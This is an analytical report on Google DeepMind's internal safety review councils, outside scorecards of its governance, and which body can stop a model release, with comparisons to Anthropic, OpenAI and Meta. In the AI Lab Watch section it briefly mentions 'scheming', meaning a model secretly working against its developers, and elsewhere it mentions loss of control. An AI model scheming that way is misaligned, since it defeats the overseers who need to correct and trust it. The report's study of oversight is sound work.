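# Outside Assessments of Google DeepMind's Internal Safety Governance

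## Google DeepMind's review councils and the company's case for them

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Google, a subsidiary of the holding company Alphabet. It builds the Gemini models that run in Google's chatbot, search engine and cloud services. DeepMind started as an independent company in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Brain, a team from Google's research division, to form Google DeepMind.

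Like other developers of large AI models, Google DeepMind reviews its own work before release. An internal review council is a standing group of employees, usually senior ones, who carry out this review. A project team brings the council a plan and the results of its safety tests. The members question the team, compare the plan with the company's rules, and then either give advice or make a decision. Executives can proceed despite a council's objections unless it has stopping power, meaning formal authority to block or reverse a release.

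Three outside groups have graded Google DeepMind's safety governance: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI; SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management; and AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies on safety. They mostly found it weak. The system centres on four bodies, which Google describes only briefly in public.

### The four bodies

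The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) has the widest remit. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated web page, it evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's public statement of what it will and will not do with the technology. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, co-chair the council. Google lists no other members on the page. It says the council acts on its findings by "advising and partnering with research and product teams". The council may have powers beyond advising, but Google does not claim any there.

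Ibrahim's other duties bear on the council's independence, meaning how free its members are, in their pay, appointment and reporting line, from the executives whose decisions they review. The World Economic Forum's short profile *Lila Ibrahim* lists operations, policy, communications and personnel among her responsibilities, along with governance and ethics. As chair, she is senior enough to get a warning heard, but she is also responsible for much of the business that a warning would disrupt.

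The standard the council applies can also change. In February 2025, Google removed a pledge from its AI Principles that had ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A project that the RSC would have had to fault in 2024 could therefore pass a year later, even if the project itself had not changed.

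Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), leads the second body, the AGI Safety Council. AGI means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Google DeepMind says the council works closely with the RSC to guard against extreme risks from such systems. The company's Frontier Safety Framework is its published set of rules for finding and handling severe risks from its most capable models. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) also assigned the council to review the framework periodically. On its web page, Google does not name the council's other members or say whether the council can refuse anything.

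Google's own account gives only the third body a clear power to decide. Google writes in its *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, that its model launches go to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". Applications built on the models instead go through central risk reviews by experts and several forums for particular kinds of product. Google does not say in that passage who sits on the Launch Review forum, who chairs it, whether it has ever turned a model down or whether an executive can overrule it. If the members are the same executives who want the release, the forum's approval is little more than a formality.

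The AGI Futures Council is the most senior of the four and the least involved in individual releases. Google describes its members as senior managers of Google and directors of Alphabet. They advise the board and management on strategy, giving "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Their topics include technical safety and security, the spread of benefits, ambitious science projects and international standards.

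Google does not name the directors on the council. In *Google*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, Woo (2026) lists among Alphabet's directors the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the chief executive Sundar Pichai, and John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. The omission matters because a director on the council could be Pichai, who runs the company, or someone with no part in running it. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan described Brin as "incredibly hands-on" in the company's AI work.

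The RSC and the AGI Safety Council probably still exist, but no dated statement confirms that they operate under those names today. The passage on "governance forums" in Google's February report covers only the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council. However, that passage deals mainly with launches, and the RSC also reviews research and partnerships, so its absence is weak evidence that it has closed. The web page that describes the two councils is undated, but it refers to continuing updates of the Frontier Safety Framework. The first update dates from February 2025, according to the version history in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, so the description is probably no older than that. Renaming is also possible, since a machine-generated summary of what Google DeepMind (2023) submitted to the British government's AI Safety Summit calls the oversight body a "Responsible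 AI Council".

### Earlier panels with outside members

None of the four bodies has a publicly known member from outside the company, apart from any non-executive directors on the AGI Futures Council. Google and DeepMind have promised or set up panels with outside members three times.

The first review council was an ethics board, which DeepMind's founders made a condition of the sale to Google in 2014. Google never published the board's membership. According to press accounts, the board met once, in 2015, and then lapsed without an announcement. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give them independence. In 2021 Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had refused and ended the talks. One option discussed was nonprofit status, according to The Verge Today's account of her report.

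The second panel was a group of Independent Reviewers that DeepMind appointed in 2016 for DeepMind Health, its medical division, which was handling British hospital patients' records. The reviewers were public figures from medicine, politics and technology, led by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. They had a budget to commission their own audits, and they published critical annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In November 2018, Google announced that it would absorb the division's main product team into a new Google Health unit. DeepMind disbanded the panel, reasoning that a body designed for a British operation did not suit a global one.

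Google's own Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted little more than a week. The company announced its eight members in late March 2019. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. One of the other members resigned. Google dissolved the council in early April, before it met.

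One panel went silent, one ended in a reorganisation, and one ended after a staff revolt, which hardly proves that Google was unwilling to hear outsiders. But in all three cases, the company that the panel was meant to watch could close it without any outside party having a say. The health reviewers are the strongest example, because a reorganisation ended their panel, not any finding against their work.

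### The case for internal review

Google defends its present system first by pointing to the number of checks. Its February report describes a process that starts with researching new risks and writing policies. Staff then test models against those policies, reduce the risks they find, review the launch and monitor the product in use. Governance forums operate throughout. Testing includes red teaming, in which specialists deliberately attack a system to find failures that standard tests miss. One such team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. The reasoning, also used in aviation and medicine, is that if one check misses a fault, another should catch it. This works only to the extent that the checks can fail independently. Several reviews that all report to the same few executives give less protection against a decision by those executives than their number suggests.

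A second argument is that people who work close to the models know them better. In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Google said it was moving its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Tom Lue, then DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, gave a related reason in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025): a company at the front of capabilities must also be at the front of safety.

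Google DeepMind's technical rules lend some support to its case for internal review. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Testers must give a model suitable tools and computing power, or they will underestimate how close it is to a threshold. For one threshold, the ability to speed up AI research itself, the company may also use figures on how fast its own research is accelerating, which outsiders do not have. Google DeepMind also concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", which is a reason to want assessors who know the model well, but equally a reason to care who employs them.

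The AGI Futures Council's strength is its seniority. Alphabet's directors have their own legal duties and authority over management, which an outside panel of academics would lack, so they can act on any safety concern that reaches them through the council. Google has published no example of this happening, though a council that advises a board in private would seldom produce a public one.

Google also released a report with Gemini 3 on how it had tested the model against the framework's thresholds and why it judged the model safe to deploy. It publishes model cards too, which describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, although the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the public could use the model. These reports let outside experts dispute the company's reasoning, but Google chooses which evidence to include.

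The strongest part of Google's case is the early access it gives outside testers. It gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3, and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, which it describes as independent evaluators. A formal agreement with the institute also provides for access to proprietary models, joint reports and shared research. Google (2025) told the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects reports on AI companies' practices, that outside groups design their own tests. For Gemini 1.5, these groups included subject experts and a government body. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week. Some probed the model by hand and described what they found, while others built automated tests and reported numerical results.

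The results then go to the internal team and the governance groups, so the people who approve a release need not rely only on tests by the people who built the model. This addresses much of the concern about a company assessing its own work, but the same people still decide whether to release the model. Google commits to outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and the testers examine the model, while the raters' complaint is largely about the company.

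### The change of leadership in 2026

Much of this case depends on people's positions in the company, and Google changed many of them in August and September 2026. On 5 August, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Hassabis keeps an advisory role.

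Engineers who spoke to Nolan thought DeepMind was losing some of its separation from Google because it no longer has its own chief executive. A Google spokesperson replied that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The change may affect release reviews less than the new job titles suggest, since a source told Axios (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026) that Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent releases. There is clearer evidence of commercial pressure. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by early August, and Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate". The engineers blamed the delays on neglect of the model's coding skills, so the missed dates don't show that a safety review held the model back.

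In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move in early September to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Some members feared losing their research independence and their access to Gemini's developers. Several asked to transfer to teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google responded that bringing its responsibility teams together would make them better able to inform the safety of its models.

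That may prove true, but it is hard to reconcile with Google's reasoning in April 2024, when it moved responsibility staff into DeepMind to be near the models. Policy and safety were also not strictly separate before the transfer. According to Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue*, Lue's job at DeepMind covers legal affairs, public policy and the teams for frontier safety and governance.

Legg is also managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, which Google launched on 16 September and which he leads with Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum where company and outside researchers publish on AGI's effects on society, but mentions no role for it in reviewing releases.

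The effect of all this on the four bodies is unknown. Pichai and Hassabis mention none of them in their messages. Legg may still lead the AGI Safety Council. King's title suggests that the team in global affairs could be hers. If so, one of the RSC's two chairs may now answer to the executives who run Google's lobbying.

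## How three scorecards rate Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind third of nine companies, SaferAI ranks it fifth of twelve, and AI Lab Watch ranks it second of seven. The rankings differ mainly because the raters read different documents and count different things. All three finished their latest scores before Google reorganised DeepMind in August and September 2026, so the grades apply to the company as Hassabis ran it.

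### The Future of Life Institute: a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of the institute's scorecard. It uses 37 indicators, such as bug bounties and watermarking, grouped into six domains. Staff collect facts on each indicator from model cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. They also send the companies a survey, which Google DeepMind and four others answered for this edition. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026.

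Seven outside experts then read the evidence and give each company letter grades in the domains they know best. The panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. The institute sets no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

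| Domain | Indicators | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | 9 | C | B- | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | C | B- | C+ | C- |
| Existential safety | 4 | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | C- | B | C | D+ |
| Information sharing | 10 | B- | B+ | B- | D+ |
| Overall score | 37 | 2.01 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 |

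Google DeepMind scored 2.01, a C. Reviewers credited it with documented testing for dangerous capabilities and a sound scheme for protecting its models from theft. They marked it down for having no explicit strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, though they still rated it above most rivals in this area because of its research record. They also saw a gap between Hassabis's public statements about AI risk and Google's conduct towards proposed regulation.

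The governance grade has little effect on the overall score, as a rough reconstruction shows. In the table's order, Google DeepMind's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.0, 2.0, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.7, which average 1.95. The published score is slightly higher, probably because the institute uses the reviewers' averages before rounding them to letters. If the governance grade rose from C- to Anthropic's B and nothing else changed, the published score would rise by about 0.22 (1.3 divided by 6) to about 2.23, still below OpenAI's. A drop to an F would lower the current score by only 0.28.

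Even the governance grade depends less on review councils than its name suggests. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers whether the company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. Internal oversight comes up mainly in the safety frameworks domain, under an indicator called "risk governance", which covers who is responsible for a risk and who independently oversees its handling. The institute does not publish grades for individual indicators, so outsiders cannot tell how much the councils contributed to the C in that domain. Its plainest criticism of the councils is in the written recommendations, where it says it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives.

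Google DeepMind's position has changed little since 2025. It ranked ahead of OpenAI in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in December 2024, but fell behind the following summer, as Hardin (2025) announced for the institute in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. It scored 2.08 overall, with a C- for governance, in the winter edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and 2.01 overall in a later one. This drop is not good evidence of decline, because between those two editions the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and Trager joined the panel. Either change could move an average by 0.07.

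The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, so reviewers struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also acknowledges that its staff cannot verify what a company reports about itself and have to assume it is true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

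### SaferAI: the text of the framework

SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The scores below are from the previous round, which SaferAI published in December 2025 and later revised, so Google DeepMind's current rating may differ.

In that round SaferAI compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight:

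- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds known and unknown dangers and works out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and whether it turns that limit into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and monitoring after release.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, who audits it, and what the company tells outsiders.

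Each criterion gets one of seven marks from 0% to 100%. A mark of 0% means the framework does not mention the topic, 25% means it addresses the topic partially, and 50% means it addresses the topic moderately but with important gaps. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

Google DeepMind scored 22% on identification, 21% on analysis, 27% on treatment and 11% on governance, which gives 20% overall. Anthropic led with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, Meta had 21%, and the median company had 18%. Google DeepMind is therefore slightly above the middle in total but tenth of twelve on governance, where the median was 20% and Anthropic reached 49%. (One passage of SaferAI's own discussion puts Google DeepMind's governance score at 12%.)

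All of these scores are low partly because SaferAI chose criteria that describe mature industries, and it accepts that AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices. To check what is feasible now, it also scored an imaginary company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. That company would get about 51% overall and 75% on governance. The governance figure is more damaging because it suggests that other AI companies have already written down the commitments Google DeepMind lacks.

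Google DeepMind did better on technical matters. It was the only company whose framework covered all four risk areas SaferAI suggests: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It earned 75% for describing how secure a model should be at each level of danger, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. But it got only 10% for defining how much risk it would accept, because its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without saying what counts as heightened or severe.

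SaferAI now rates only frameworks, but its first ratings, in October 2024, drew on everything a company had published, including research papers and model cards. It narrowed the scope because a framework commits a company to future conduct, while a paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. The old approach also favoured large companies, which publish more. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of safety research, so the change probably hurt its rating.

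In the best-known comparison, from July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind's score had fallen since October 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken it. If SaferAI had already narrowed its scope by July 2025, as the close match with its later scores suggests, some of the fall came from that change. SaferAI attributes Meta's narrow lead in the later round to the wording of the two frameworks. Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

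Some of that wording became looser between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 2.0 set one threshold at AI that could substantially speed up AI progress, for instance to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 2.0 also named the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council as reviewing bodies, and version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered its marks for both changes.

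The second change shows the limits of rating a document, because the score would have fallen even if the councils had kept meeting exactly as before. A company could also gain marks by describing a committee that does nothing. SaferAI acknowledges both problems and says that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell from a company's documents how careful it is.

Grading the text is still useful because a published commitment gives outsiders something definite to hold a company to, and the law increasingly enforces such commitments. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. A vague framework is harder to violate, which makes it less useful for holding a company accountable.

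The scores are also based on an older version. In an announcement it has since updated, Google DeepMind (2025) says it added "tracked capability levels" in version 3.1 on 17 April 2026 to catch less extreme risks earlier. SaferAI had marked version 3.0 down for relying mostly on a single threshold in each area, so the new version addresses at least part of that criticism. Google DeepMind also promises in the announcement to give more detail on its risk management process. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had version 3.1 and still criticised the lack of clear authority over decisions.

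### AI Lab Watch: one researcher's scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, wrote that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025. His aim was narrower than the other raters'. He describes himself as worried about powerful AI "causing an existential catastrophe". He listed actions that companies could take to prevent one and scored each company on what it had publicly done.

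In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave Google DeepMind an overall score of 21%, behind Anthropic at 27% and ahead of OpenAI at 17% and Meta at 5%. The overall score is a weighted average of seven categories.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind's score | Points added to its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 7.8 |
| Preventing scheming | 21% | 8% | 1.7 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 7.8 |
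| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risk | 8% | 13% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 1.6 |

Scheming means a model secretly working against its developers. Google DeepMind scored 8% in that category, the highest of the seven companies, which suggests how demanding the standard was. Nearly three quarters of the company's total score came from testing for risks and supporting safety research. Much of that research is of a kind SaferAI no longer counts, which helps explain why Google DeepMind was far ahead of Meta on this scorecard but slightly behind it on SaferAI's.

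None of the seven categories covers internal governance, so the 21% score is almost no evidence for or against Google DeepMind's councils.

### Objections to the scorecards

Google's defenders could fairly object that the raters count missing information as failure. Because SaferAI reads only the framework, it gives no credit for the company's web page on the Responsibility and Safety Council or for the February report, in which the Launch Review forum has power to approve models. Google could probably raise its governance score by copying a few paragraphs from these documents into the framework. However, it named review councils in version 2.0 and later removed the names. SaferAI found no published explanation for the revisions it marked down, so it is reasonable to count the omission against the framework, but the omission doesn't show that the councils have stopped working.

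The grades are also less precise than they look. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so a C- could reflect broad agreement or an average of quite different opinions. One reviewer might care mostly about whistleblowing and another about legal structure. At SaferAI, one researcher made the first pass on governance for every company before two colleagues checked the results, and the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is a matter of judgement. The one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking therefore means little. The gap between Google DeepMind's 11% on governance and Anthropic's 49% is too large for such judgement calls to explain.

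SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every mark, so Google or anyone else can contest a particular judgement. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall and second on governance. This affects the ranking and slightly raises the ceiling against which SaferAI measures everyone else, but it doesn't affect Google DeepMind's own score.

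Another objection is that SaferAI and AI Lab Watch concentrate on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over AI, while the Responsibility and Safety Council has a wider remit. The council could be good at catching privacy problems or unfair treatment of users and get almost no credit for it from either. The Future of Life Institute does grade current harms, but they count for a sixth of its total, and the grade is based on results such as benchmark scores and lawsuits, not on the reviews that may have prevented other harms.

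The institute's own views also affect its scorecard. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be controlled, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company can refuse to endorse a ban and still review its models carefully. But these are only two of the ten indicators on information sharing, the domain where Google DeepMind earned its best grade, so they can't explain its low marks in other domains.

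The raters' similar results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the raters share material. The Future of Life Institute takes its safety framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings. The institute's reviewers assign the grades themselves, but they use SaferAI's categories. For the existential safety domain, the institute draws on AI Lab Watch's list of technical research. The summer 2025 edition also included SaferAI's grades for the frameworks, according to Hardin.

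The reviewers reach some conclusions of their own, rating Google DeepMind above Meta on both frameworks and governance, where SaferAI rates it below. Both groups read much the same documents and found Google DeepMind's lines of authority unclear. Their agreement is fairly good evidence about what Google has published, but much weaker evidence about how the councils behave when a release is in dispute, because neither group has seen the councils' records.

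## Whether any internal body can stop a release

The complaint about Google DeepMind's lines of authority concerns who decides whether to release a model, who may overrule that decision, and who appoints those who can overrule it. Appointment matters because a reviewer whom the chief executive can replace is unlikely to keep opposing him for long. Google has published a partial answer on who decides and almost nothing on who may overrule the decision or who appoints them.

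### Authority in the Frontier Safety Framework

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that it "remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". Much of the evidence it gave its reviewers is a list of what it could not find in version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework: a named decision-maker, an executive responsible for risk, an advisory committee with expertise in risk, an internal or external audit function, and a board committee for risk or audit. It compared the framework with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to have a board committee or independent body oversee severe risks and to put someone in charge of internal assurance.

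Google DeepMind added a three-sentence section called "Governance and Accountability" in version 3.1. Google begins by describing its governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive" but names no part of it, which supports the institute's finding.

Google states that responsibilities for assessing and reducing risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". If that is true, employees may know exactly who can refuse a launch, even though outsiders do not.

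The section ends with legal, compliance and safety reviews, "with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". This counts slightly against the institute's finding, because it suggests that staff who disagree have a way to raise a dispute. But escalation normally means passing a dispute upwards, and Google doesn't say who makes the final decision. If the chief executive does, staff can raise objections but won't get an independent decision.

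*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI, calls the new version a meaningful improvement but raises a similar objection, that Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post also notes that the framework now refers to "Google", where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". The people who decide may therefore work outside the laboratory.

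Google has a better defence in other parts of the framework, which let an internal body block a release rather than only advise on it. Once a model reaches a threshold, Google DeepMind allows its external release "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Residual risk is the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. The same unnamed function reviews important changes to the safety case after launch, but Google does not state that the function can withdraw a model.

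The institute's point about audit also needs a qualification, because Google does commit to some internal checking. It assesses its own adherence to the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result. This is less than an audit in the usual sense, because Google does not promise that the assessors will be separate from the people whose work they assess.

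The institute appears to have overlooked the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council, which Google described in February 2026, almost four months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Its evidence on risk governance and company structure mentions neither. The other two scorecards would not have counted them in any case.

Including the forum would change part of the finding. The institute is right that the framework identifies no decision-maker, but Google names one in its February report. The forum may be the "governance function" mentioned in the framework, though Google has not confirmed this, and it is still unknown whether executives can overrule the forum. Including the AGI Futures Council would change the finding less, because the council only advises and so is not the board risk committee the institute was looking for.

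The councils that Google named in version 2.0 had a clearer role. According to the institute, they reviewed and approved the company's response plans for models approaching a threshold. This is the best published evidence that the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council has ever done more than advise. Google may have removed the names because councils change and a framework that lists them soon goes out of date, but it could still have described the councils' powers without naming them.

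No later version seems to have filled the gap. Google DeepMind listed version 3.1 as its latest in July 2026, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, still assesses the model against the "tracked" levels that version 3.1 introduced.

### How Google judges a risk acceptable

The identity of the decision-maker would matter less if the rules left little to decide. In fact they leave a great deal. Google DeepMind treats a model that has reached no threshold as acceptable for release. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it has to meet two conditions:

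- **Safeguards** must reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level before any external release. This condition does not apply to internal use or further development.
- **Security** around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, must reach a recommended level. Google can also accept a lower level that it judges adequate, for instance because it matches the protection that similar models have, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

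For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the safeguards condition also covers high-risk internal uses, such as letting the model do that research. Google does not define "acceptable" in any of these rules. It says safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Two honest reviewers could apply that standard to the same test results and disagree, so the outcome depends heavily on who the reviewers are.

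When judging misuse, Google may also consider what other companies have already released. It reasons that if a public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little to the existing risk.

Considering what rivals have already released is sensible for a single decision. A terrorist who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from a second one, and withholding Google's would deprive ordinary users of it while protecting few people. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all the others, and each new release looks harmless compared with the last. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised this objection about the whole industry, warning of a race to the bottom.

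The clause also makes internal objections less likely to succeed, because safety staff could show that a model is dangerous and still fail to show that it makes the world more dangerous than it already is. Google limits the clause by not listing rivals' models among the factors for judging safeguards on AI research capabilities, but it can still consider those models when deciding how much security is enough.

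### The earlier promise to pause

One of the institute's reviewers accused Google DeepMind of having "effectively voided" its earlier commitments to pause. In support, the institute compares versions of the framework. Google wrote in version 1.0, from May 2024, that in certain circumstances "we would put on hold further deployment or development". In version 2.0, from February 2025, it wrote that a response plan "may involve" such a hold. The institute found no commitment to pause in version 3.0 or 3.1.

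The charge is largely right about development. Version 3.1 does not commit Google DeepMind to stop building a model if its safeguards against misuse are inadequate. Only the security condition applies during development, and Google has given itself several ways to satisfy it. This matters because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and executives will find it harder to give up a model once they have paid to finish it.

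Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a threshold still cannot go to outside users until the governance function accepts the residual risk. If the function refuses, the release is on hold, whether or not Google uses that phrase, so "voided" is too strong a word for what changed on deployment. Google did remove an explicit promise that outsiders could quote back to the company.

Google's rivals have weakened their commitments too. The institute reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, and now commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. Meta replaced "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model at its "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without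 comparable safeguards. In 2026, while still DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis said he would support a pause if other leading companies stopped at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar statements with the same condition.

### The same powers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

The table shows who holds these powers at the four companies. The entries for the three rivals come from the institute's summary of their published rules as of June 2026, except for the later change to Anthropic's share structure.

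| Company | Who approves a release | Who may overrule | Who appoints the overruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Not published | Not published |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive, who has the final say | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one situation; otherwise unclear | The trust elects most of the board; existing trustees choose new trustees |
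| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee | The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Nobody named; the board has general oversight | Not applicable |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, but the chief executive makes the final decision. The two then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The institute considers it unclear whether the board or the trust can veto the decision. But both must explicitly approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little to the risk from competitors. Google may use much the same argument with no published duty to take it to Alphabet's board.

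Anthropic's trust gives it a better way than most companies have to appoint people who can overrule management, but the founders keep considerable power. Under the structure described in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The chief executive is one of those founders. The trust's power has no end date but can be changed by amendment. The trust protects safety only if its directors are willing to oppose the founders, which no share structure can guarantee.

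Of the four, OpenAI has the clearest formal power to stop a release. Its Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several departments, advises on whether safeguards are good enough. Leadership can reject the advice, but the Safety and Security Committee "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". The committee belongs to the foundation that controls the commercial company, so on paper it is independent of the executives it oversees.

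The institute still wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the advisory group. It is also unclear how much of each company's system is working. OpenAI told the institute that it was still implementing its framework, while Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented. Only Google DeepMind claimed full implementation. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a vague framework is easier to implement fully than a detailed one.

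Meta is clear about who decides, so outsiders would know who was responsible for a bad decision, but its structure offers little independence. The Chief AI Officer approves deployment and also supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who runs the risk assessments. The board oversees regulatory compliance, but Meta has not specified any power for it over releases.

None of these three companies lets safety staff overrule the chief executive, and there is a reasonable case for that. Executives answer to the board, regulators and courts for what the company does. A staff council with an absolute veto would bear little of that responsibility. It could also make the wrong decision, since safety tests are uncertain and delay has drawbacks. A board committee avoids much of this problem because directors already have authority over management. Google could therefore meet the institute's criticism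 by giving a committee of Alphabet's non-executive directors, rather than the Responsibility and Safety Council, the power to stop a release, and by publishing the rule.

### A disputed launch under each company's rules

Suppose a new model reaches a company's threshold for helping people make biological weapons. Safety staff have built safeguards, but some attackers still get past them in tests, and the staff conclude that the remaining risk is too high. Executives want to launch next week. They point out that a rival's public model is about as capable and has weaker safeguards.

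At Meta, reviewers would examine the residual risk, and the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk could demand more tests or safeguards. If the director sided with the staff but the Chief AI Officer did not, the launch would probably go ahead, because the officer has final approval. According to the institute, Meta is developing a confidential way for staff to report breaches of its framework, but the reports would go to the same two officials and an internal governance function. Meta would also have to publish its reasons for accepting the risk, though possibly not until launch.

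At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would recommend against release and leadership would overrule it. The Safety and Security Committee could then stop the launch, but only if it learned of the dispute in time and chose to act, because the framework, as the institute summarises it, does not require the committee to approve each release. The executives could also cite the rival's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing OpenAI's own requirements.

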